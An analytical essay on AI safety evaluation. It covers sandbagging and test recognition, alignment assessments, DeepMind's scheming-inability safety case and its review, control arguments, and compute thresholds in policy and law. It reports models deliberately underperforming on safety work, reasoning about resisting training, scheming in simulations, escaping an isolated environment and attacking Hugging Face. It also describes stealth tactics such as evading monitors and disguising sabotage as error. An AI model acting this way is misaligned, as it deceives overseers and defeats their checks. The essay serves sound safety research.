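A model that underperforms only during tests must first recognise them, as GPT-5 sometimes did. Jang and colleagues looked for a related ability in frontier models that nobody had trained to sandbag. When the models had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back so that training would not change them. They did so more often when they discovered the information in their surroundings than when their instructions stated it. The models could already reason about such plans but fell short mostly in acting on them.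 These results suggest that tests which only tell a model about its situation may underestimate how often it would consider holding back.

A model's written output also gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without saying so. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to underperform without first writing out a decision to do so, because future systems may not need to write it out. Testers would have to examine such systems' internal activity with probes, which are still hard to trust.

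Written reasoning is also weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model to make it look acceptable. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research noticed that Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 seemed to mention in passing that the company trains on the model's written reasoning. They could not tell whether the company did this intentionally.

### Testing what a model tends to do

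Whether a model tries its best is a question for an alignment assessment, which looks for a tendency to act against the wishes of the developer or users rather than for an ability. Fine-tuning can correct a capability result for sandbagging, but not an alignment result, because training the model on examples of good behaviour would change the tendency that the testers want to measure. They have to detect bad behaviour in the model as it is, so the detection rate matters even more than in a capability evaluation.

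In July 2026 Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argued that the true-positive rate of pre-release alignment assessments, the share of misaligned models they would flag, had only weak experimental support. If a model had a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned and passed an assessment that caught only half of misaligned models, the chance would still be at least 5%. To measure the rate, researchers would need realistic misaligned models to test, and the auditing game shows how much the result depends on how those models are made.

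Pan nevertheless largely accepted Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos Preview. In passages reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic says it believes the model has no significant coherent misaligned goals. It also says the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released so far. These statements are compatible because a more capable model can do more damage when it misunderstands a request or acts badly in a particular case.

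A verdict like this can be reasonable even when the detection rate is uncertain, if there are other reasons to think serious misalignment is unlikely. Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update of April 2026 starts with such background expectations, including how people use the model, experience with earlier models and possible sources of misalignment. If such evidence justified lowering the chance of misalignment from 10% to 2% before the assessment, the chance for a model that passed would be only about 1%, even if the assessment missed half of misaligned models. But experience with earlier models may be a poor guide to a much more capable one.

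Outside tests can also help. UK AISI simulated AI safety research inside a company to see whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage the work. This too is an alignment assessment, since it measures whether a model is inclined to sabotage research, and a model that passes might still be capable of sabotage.

Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before allowing wider internal use of it as an agent. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Testers could not easily reproduce long-running work on a network in a one-day review. IST concludes that evaluation before deployment is still necessary but should not be the main means of control.

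Three days after publishing the Alignment Risk Update, Anthropic clarified that some of its statements about risk covered only failures similar to those already found in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk. It added that its attempts to defeat the monitoring system had tested only one key component. These limits matter if monitoring is supposed to catch problems that the assessment misses.

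OpenAI disclosed that the frontier model Astra consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance capabilities. In November 2026 Pan called this covert underperformance concerning, though she thought it unlikely that ambitious goals were behind it. Even without such goals, a model that holds back on safety research could leave its developer with weaker safeguards, and its poor results there would not show that it was incapable of better work.

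## An argument from inability: Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its outside review

A developer can avoid the question of what a model tends to do by arguing that the model could not cause serious harm even if it had harmful aims. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for harmful scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and others examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues then tried to apply the argument to an imaginary company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026).

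### The parts of a safety case

DeepMind presented its argument as a safety case. A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "model M cannot help an untrained person attack the water utility". The claims beneath it give the reasons, in this example that every such attack requires finding flaws in code and that M cannot find them. Evidence, such as M's score of 7 out of 40 on the hacking exercises, supports the lowest claims. A defeater is a reason one of these steps might fail. The first reason fails if an attacker can instead trick an employee into revealing a password, and the second may fail if weak elicitation understated M's ability. The developer must answer each defeater or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

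In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, and argue that AI developers have borrowed only part of the method. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the product is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only part of the evidence. Most AI safety cases, including DeepMind's, argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it.

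### How DeepMind's argument works

The top claim was that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its aims conflicted with the developer's. The deployment was internal, so the main worry was that the model might sabotage the company's code, research or decisions while staff were using it.

DeepMind supported this with two claims. The first was that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled people. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how AI models are deployed and overseen, finding out more, and using that knowledge to pursue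 an aim. DeepMind cited what it called expert consensus that this second ability is necessary.

The second claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two abilities. If severe harm requires both, lacking either is enough for safety, so the argument can still hold if one group of tests gives the wrong result. Suppose the stealth and awareness results each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then 4%. If either ability were enough to cause severe harm, the developer would have to show that the model lacked both, and the chance of at least one mistake would be 36%. The claim that harm requires both abilities therefore makes the chance of error nine times lower in this example, but no test of the model can establish that claim. The 4% figure also assumes independent errors, but a model that deliberately underperformed could do so in both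 groups of tests.

### Five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness

DeepMind compared models with a small number of people on the five stealth tests. One test required the model to find and take an opportunity for subversion, then alter or delete the traces without being caught by later checks. Another required it to phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both, and the reviewers considered these the most informative results. The model also did badly on a long strategic task that involved breaking rules, but a model that was merely poor at planning would fail that too.

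The reviewers counted the other two tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, which measured whether models could sabotage people's decisions, models swayed those decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. Barrett and colleagues note that the comparison with people went against DeepMind's claim on two of the five stealth tests. DeepMind advised taking the human scores "with a pinch of salt".

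The eleven tests of situational awareness were much alike. In nine, the model could complete its task only if it realised it had to change a configuration file, which holds a program's settings. Of the other two, one involved repairing a broken tool and the other getting information from logs. Most tests took place in a single session on a Linux computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably find and remove the hidden obstacles, and its pass rate was below a minimum that DeepMind had set somewhat arbitrarily.

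DeepMind could infer inability from these scores only by assuming that a model with the dangerous ability would have passed. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They counted the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct ones. A model that understood its situation could also fail them by giving up too easily or using its tools badly.

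### What the reviewers found

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the AI risk organisation SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then tried to show that the system was unsafe, a safety engineering technique that counteracts a developer's bias towards its own conclusion. Two of them checked the logic of one branch each and then criticised each other's work. The team also mapped possible routes to severe harm and wrote three counter-cases arguing that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

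The reviewers found the safety case's top claim incomplete. It covered all severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument supporting it covered only harm from scheming. It said the model "could not" cause such harm, while the paper's abstract said "almost certainly incapable". It also did not specify whether the deployment meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees.

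DeepMind had also not adequately defined "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". To continue, the reviewers defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without an adequate definition of basic situational awareness, nobody can say what score would have shown that a model had it.

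The review lists 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already pointed out. DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had meant it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. If DeepMind meant the case as research, the missing risk estimates matter less, but the link between the tests and the claim is still weak. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually open about its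 reasoning.

DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from the company. Version 3.1 of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released ten days earlier, includes a level for tracking stealth and situational awareness.

### Which defeaters more testing could answer

DeepMind could correct the top claim by rewording it, but three of the defeaters are harder to answer. The most serious is that a model may not need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in July 2024 disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. In both cases, a single change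 got past ordinary controls even though nobody was trying to hide it.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But sabotage that looks like an ordinary mistake might get past the same controls. Neither more tests of the model nor clearer definitions alone would answer this defeater. It requires evidence about the company's safeguards rather than the model's inability. The developer would have to specify its oversight and then measure it, for example by planting harmful changes in its code and counting how many its staff catch.

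Another defeater is that DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, while staff would use it with tools, memory and other software. The model might learn how people oversee it from its instructions, or gather such details in memory over many sessions. The surrounding software might also combine steps that look harmless individually into a harmful sequence. The developer could largely answer this defeater by defining and testing the complete system, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever the tools or permissions changed.

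The model may also have underperformed on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but took no measures against it. This is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model with enough of it could recognise the tests and deliberately fail them. Neither more tests of the same kind nor clearer definitions would solve this problem. Fine-tuning on correct solutions can recover hidden abilities, but nine of the awareness tests depend on the same trick. Training might teach the model that trick, so a high score afterwards would not show that the model was aware before training.

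The reviewers go further and argue that tests of behaviour alone can never give enough assurance for systems that could cause severe harm. They say such systems typically require failure probabilities of about one in a billion. By the earlier rule of thumb, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion independent trials without a failure. A developer could reasonably defend a less strict target, but DeepMind did not set one.

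### The same argument inside a larger safety case

Barrett and colleagues imagined RobotCorp, a company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. They first tried to use DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component, as a carmaker might rely on a supplier's safety case for the brakes.

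DeepMind's argument did not work for RobotCorp, which considers a loss above $10 million or a single death unacceptable and so gets little reassurance from an argument about billion-dollar harms. The argument also depended on DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer does not acquire with the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that it was really a control argument, meaning an argument that safeguards would prevent the harm whatever the model tried to do.

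Another open, high-severity defeater they list is that tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the tested model lacked. They did not measure this effect. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together, shows that how models are deployed can matter.

RobotCorp's revised safety case aims to keep the chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, and allots a quarter of that risk, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. For harm through the robots' software, it combines the inability argument with two safeguards. Engineers and automated tools check the agent's code before it enters the product. If harmful code gets through, physical limits on the robots that software cannot override contain its effects.

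If inability were the only protection, and a model able to scheme would certainly cause harm, RobotCorp could accept at most a 1 in 40,000 chance that the model could scheme. With the safeguards, RobotCorp can assume that the model will attempt sabotage. For example, if the code checks miss 1 attempt in 100, the physical limits fail to contain 1 in 400, and the two failures are independent, a single attempt has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing harm.

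Defeaters that would invalidate a pure inability argument therefore matter less here. If the model recognised a capability test and failed it on purpose, the inability argument would no longer hold, but the code checks would still work because they examine what the agent writes. Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters, 11 of which concern the inability argument, and they expect to drop that argument from any future version.

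The safeguards also have defeaters. If one cause had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling both the checks and the physical limits, the chance that an attempt causes harm would rise to about 1 in 1,000, or about 40 times the allowed limit. The agent might also help write the tools that check its code, and those tools could then share its blind spots. The safety case assumes that the agent codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer but cannot alter the system that runs the checks. It therefore still depends on a kind of inability, enforced by the company's security. Such security can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment in July.

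Safeguards are easier to test than inability, however. Nobody has 299 dangerous models to show that a capability test catches 99% of such models, but engineers could write 299 sabotaged pieces of code and see whether the checks catch them all. The result would be too optimistic if the agent could devise sabotage the engineers had not thought of. Barrett and colleagues had not yet gathered any evidence for RobotCorp's safeguards, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the work. They show how such an argument could be built but do not establish that the safeguards would be good enough.

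### The forecast that inability arguments would fail

In January 2025, Transformer reported Buck Shlegeris's prediction that inability arguments would fail within a year. This soon came true for helping novices with biological weapons. For large-scale hacking, it took slightly longer than he predicted, because OpenAI did not treat a model as High in this area until February 2026.

The prediction did not come true on schedule for AI research. METR was still arguing from inability in late 2025, and its evidence became much weaker only in 2026. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic was still relying on its models' weaknesses in September 2026.

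DeepMind published its inability argument for scheming in the same year that Shlegeris expected such arguments to fail. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported better results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its misalignment tests in early 2026 but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant level. By August, Barrett and colleagues thought inability arguments were probably no longer viable for the most capable models, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown stealth and situational awareness.

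METR's Lawrence Chan told Transformer that developers would replace these arguments with the claim that a model cannot do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard". To test such a claim, people act as a hostile model and try to defeat the safeguards. Chan said the field was "not at all" ready for this. Developers have since come to rely on safeguards anyway, as OpenAI does with Astra.

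A developer could instead argue that its model is aligned and would not try to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that makes this argument for every setting in which customers might use a model. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* shows why this would be hard to argue. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester tried harder to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and usually behaved more safely when they did, so the rates in ordinary use could be higher.

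## Computing power as a warning line in company policies and in law

An inability argument needs a finished model to test, but a developer knows roughly how much computing power its next model will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. If danger appeared at a predictable amount of computing power, developers could stay below that amount and governments could write it into law. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned to test their models whenever computing power had grown by a set factor. The European Union, California and New York use computing power to decide which developers must follow special rules.

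### From raw operations to effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For most language models, a good approximation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model that uses 100 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training run takes about 26 days.

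Raw compute does not account for better training methods. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, a developer that uses as much compute as before will get a stronger model. Companies have therefore used effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without those improvements. Under the more exact definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective compute has grown K-fold if a new pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as the old one would have improved with K times the training compute. A developer that doubles its raw compute and also finds a method that halves the operations needed has quadrupled its effective compute.

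K depends on which tasks the developer measures. Anthropic first proposed tracking the model's error in predicting unseen text, and later planned to use a weighted mix of data on subjects such as coding and science. Suppose a new model improves on general text as much as it would with a threefold increase in compute, and on code as much as it would with an eightfold increase. If the two count equally, their geometric mean is 4.9, so a rule that requires testing at a fourfold increase applies. If general text counts for three quarters of the total, the weighted geometric mean is 3.8 and the rule does not apply. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question.

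### Testing intervals and safety buffers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set testing intervals of 4, 2 and 6, the factors by which effective compute may grow before the developer tests again. People sometimes call these figures safety buffers, but a safety buffer is the distance between the level at which a test triggers a warning and the level thought dangerous. Only Anthropic put a number on its buffer.

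| Policy | When the developer tests | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months | Sixfold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Whenever effective compute more than doubles or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurs | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aims to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning | No figure |

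OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) requires testing as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in ability, and gives the doubling as one example of when to test.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D, Anthropic's sixfold buffer puts the alarm at D/6. In the worst case, a model just below the alarm passes its test and isn't tested again until its effective compute has grown fourfold, to two thirds of D. The alarm then goes off when the model is a 1.5-fold increase away from danger, which leaves some room for training to continue during the tests. With a fourfold buffer, the model could already be dangerous when the alarm went off.

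If an alarm was triggered, Anthropic planned to pause training unless the stronger security measures were ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

All of this assumes that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes that assumption explicit. It assumes that general ability won't make large jumps as long as compute and research effort grow gradually, but it sets no limit on how fast progress happens in calendar time. This is plausible for general ability, but a buffer has to work for particular dangerous abilities, which may rise less smoothly than general ability does.

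### How many months a buffer lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a buffer of size B lasts

t = 12 × ln B / ln g

months. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for frontier models grows about 5 times a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so algorithms improve roughly 3 times a year. Together, these figures give growth of about 15 times a year, and a fourfold buffer lasts about 6 months. If algorithms improved 6 times a year, growth would be 30 times and the buffer would last about 5 months.

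| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold buffer | Fourfold buffer | Sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15 times | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30 times | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 225 times | 1.5 months | 3.1 months | 4.0 months |

The estimate of algorithmic progress has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so algorithms could be improving by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, a fourfold buffer would last between 5 and 7.5 months. This range is narrow because the duration depends on the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so even a large error in that factor changes the duration only moderately. However, the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in past gains from pretraining, and a single company may move faster than the industry.

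The last row of the table shows a doubled pace of progress. Growth compounds, so a company that makes two years' progress in one squares its yearly growth factor, from 15 to 225. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains its threshold for AI research the same way, using the example of ninefold yearly growth becoming 81-fold. If effective compute at Anthropic were growing at the doubled pace that METR estimated in November 2026, a buffer designed to last six months would last three. Measuring raw compute would have revealed little of this acceleration, because METR found that growth in training compute did not explain it.

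A few months is not long to prepare safeguards. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. It also expected to need about 5–10% of employees working on security or related tasks to meet its ASL-3 security standard. A company that started hiring for this when it reached the trigger would probably use up most of those few months.

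Yearly averages also make growth look smoother than it is, because effective compute rises quickly during a single large training run. Suppose a developer's last model was just below the alarm level and its next one will have ten times the effective compute after a 100-day run. If effective compute accumulates evenly, the new model reaches the alarm level on day 10, four times that level on day 40, and the dangerous level, six times the alarm level, on day 60. A test on day 40 would leave 20 days, even though the table shows a sixfold buffer lasting almost eight months. A half-trained model may also look weaker than the finished one, as Anthropic warned in 2023.

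### What the companies kept and what they dropped

Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its 2026 policy, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size. Anthropic kept the fourfold testing interval but lengthened the time limit from three months to six, because testing every three months had led its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. This is a reasonable trade if the tests are weak, since repeating a test does not make it better at finding an ability it misses.

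The 2025 policy partly replaced the fixed buffer with judgement. Anthropic had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available methods of improving it after training. It also had to make an informal forecast of how the model's results might change before the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's responsible scaling officer could allow an increase of less than fourfold before stronger safeguards were in place.

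Anthropic moved to overall risk assessments in February 2026, and by version 3.4, in July, its policy no longer had a compute-based interval for testing. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It publishes a further analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules cover improvements of any kind, which a compute rule does not. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", whereas the earlier rule triggered testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, whether or not anyone at the company was worried.

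Anthropic also changed what happens after a warning. In 2023 it committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale outran its safety measures. Under what it called an "if-then" rule, if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would not deploy it or train a stronger one until safeguards were ready. The 2026 policy promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though the company may still choose to pause in other cases. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

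OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing to deployment. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, agents that are a substantial advance even if only staff use them, and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning. OpenAI can also test a model during development if it forecasts a severe risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that better reasoning allows the company to improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". Automated tests that OpenAI can run frequently suit this situation better than a rule that requires testing only when compute doubles.

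OpenAI is now rewriting that framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and applying stronger ones than before when it scales up post-training. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These changes affect the stage of development that the old testing intervals covered least well.

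Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure from later versions of its framework, which still call for regular testing and early-warning evaluations, so none of the three companies still relies on a fixed multiple of effective compute. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of 12 companies and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They recommend change logs with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic's log gives a convincing reason for dropping its sixfold buffer, which is that nobody had measured how much effective compute separated any warning sign from the danger it was meant to predict.

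### Improvements after pretraining

A buffer measured in pretraining compute also doesn't account for improvements made after pretraining. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed methods such as better prompts, access to tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. For each method they estimated a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some to more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning for these methods typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost.

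A single fivefold gain is larger than Anthropic's fourfold testing interval. It would also use up most of a sixfold buffer, leaving a 1.2-fold margin that would last less than a month at 15-fold yearly growth. A 20-fold gain would exceed the whole buffer. But these gains apply to particular tasks, and a method that helps a model answer mathematics questions may not improve its knowledge of virology. Gains also overlap, so two methods that each give a fivefold gain don't necessarily give a 25-fold gain together.

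A model might pass its test with a third of the effective compute thought dangerous. If somebody publishes a scaffold six months later that gives a 5-fold gain in effective compute on the relevant task, the model can then do what previously required 1.7 times the amount thought dangerous, without any further training.

The companies knew about this problem. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model included any model that would become dangerous with extra training or better tools costing less than 1% of the training budget, though it covered only the best techniques the company knew of at the time. OpenAI's framework from the same year described a hypothetical case in which its staff discover a much better way of prompting and then forecast that a model still in training will reach the Critical level for hacking within six months. In that case, OpenAI would have to stop training until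 it had safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment after six months' worth of later improvements had accumulated. The company measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. Six months could bring almost no improvement or a new method whose gains exceeded the whole buffer.

The gains from the methods that Davidson and colleagues studied now look modest beside those from reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. On a mathematics competition for American school students, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later put the cost of this kind of training for its R1 reasoning model at about $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported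 for the base model. These figures exclude earlier research. The improvement was in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and it does not show that a dangerous skill would improve as much.

Reinforcement learning can also use much more compute than this without crossing a threshold based on raw compute. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total would exactly double, so even a rule that required testing after more than a doubling would not apply. An effective-compute rule based on the finished model's performance would capture the improvement from reinforcement learning, but Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, before most of that improvement takes place.

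The gains from reinforcement learning are also harder to predict than those from pretraining, where developers have years of data on how error falls as compute rises. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. By 2026, the International AI Safety Report attributed recent gains increasingly to post-training. A compute buffer designed in 2023 therefore mostly guards against progress from pretraining, which mattered most at the time.

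### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A model can also perform better when its users run it with more computing power. It may write out a longer chain of reasoning, make many attempts and choose among them, or work for days as an agent. Researchers call this inference scaling. It does not change the model's weights or training compute, so rules about training cannot cover it.

In DeepSeek's experiment, for example, the same trained model's score rose from 71% to 86.7% when researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one. This required 64 times as much computation per problem. The method works only if the correct answer appears more often than any particular wrong one, so it can't create a skill that the model entirely lacks.

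AISI's hacking exercises showed the same effect on a more dangerous skill, and the newest models gained more from extra tokens than older ones had. If this continues, the gap between what a model does in a test with few tokens and what it can do with many will grow with each generation. Training-compute thresholds will then become less informative, even if training does not change.

The cost of long reasoning limits the risk from inference scaling, because someone has to pay for it each time the ability is used. Better training, by contrast, gives every user the extra ability at little extra cost. The cost of reasoning helps limit mass misuse by amateurs, who may have little money, but it offers less protection against a state, or against a model that a developer runs in thousands of copies for its own research.

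Testing with larger budgets partly accounts for inference scaling, but if a model will stay on sale for a year, its developer would also have to account for falling prices. If the cost of running the model falls by 90%, an attacker can buy ten times as many tokens for the same money.

### What the legal lines trigger

Lawmakers base their thresholds on raw training compute. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. On the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days and a run of 10^26 takes about 290 days.

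| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. |
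| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. |

The lines in these laws determine which developers have extra duties. None of the laws bans a model above its line or declares a model below it safe. Under the EU law, a company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that line as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify it. In California, a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP has none of the frontier duties, however capable the models are.

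California's law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by calling part of its training something else. But the law counts operations rather than effective compute, so a round of reinforcement learning that uses little compute hardly changes the total, even if it greatly improves the model.

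The duties are also only as strict as the frameworks that developers write. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. They scored the 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that crosses the legal line may therefore have to follow a framework that does not specify when it would stop. The scores cover only written commitments, though, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

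OpenAI keeps its legal duties separate from its own safety decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet the Californian and European rules. This framework applies legal compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. The division is sensible because OpenAI can use a compute threshold to determine which laws apply to a model, but not what the model can do.

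### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

An advantage of compute over capability tests is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists. A regulator can ask for the planned number of chips and the length of the run, and later check them against electricity use and invoices. A model cannot change this measure by sandbagging, and the measure does not depend on how hard anyone tried to elicit the model's abilities. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold spares universities and small companies while covering most of the models likely to be the first with a new dangerous ability.

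For that purpose, the line need not be exact. A false positive makes a company write reports and run tests on a harmless model, which costs far less than cancelling it. A false negative is more serious, and becomes more likely as smaller models catch up. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, another developer could reproduce it with 10^26 FLOP after one year and with 10^25 after about three. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, those times fall to about seven months and just under two years. A developer may need even less compute if it trains a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation).

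DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, shows that a capable model can stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its base model uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. This does not make R1 dangerous, but a rule based only on the threshold would not have selected it for scrutiny, so the Commission would have had to designate it separately.

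Even within a single company, a model trained with more compute may not be more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the figures. GPT-5 was still the stronger model at most tasks. Its training may have exceeded both legal thresholds, so the case does not show that the laws would have missed it. But it does show that developers cannot rank two recent models by danger from their training compute, so OpenAI could not have inferred from GPT-4.5's safety record that GPT-5 was safe because it was smaller.

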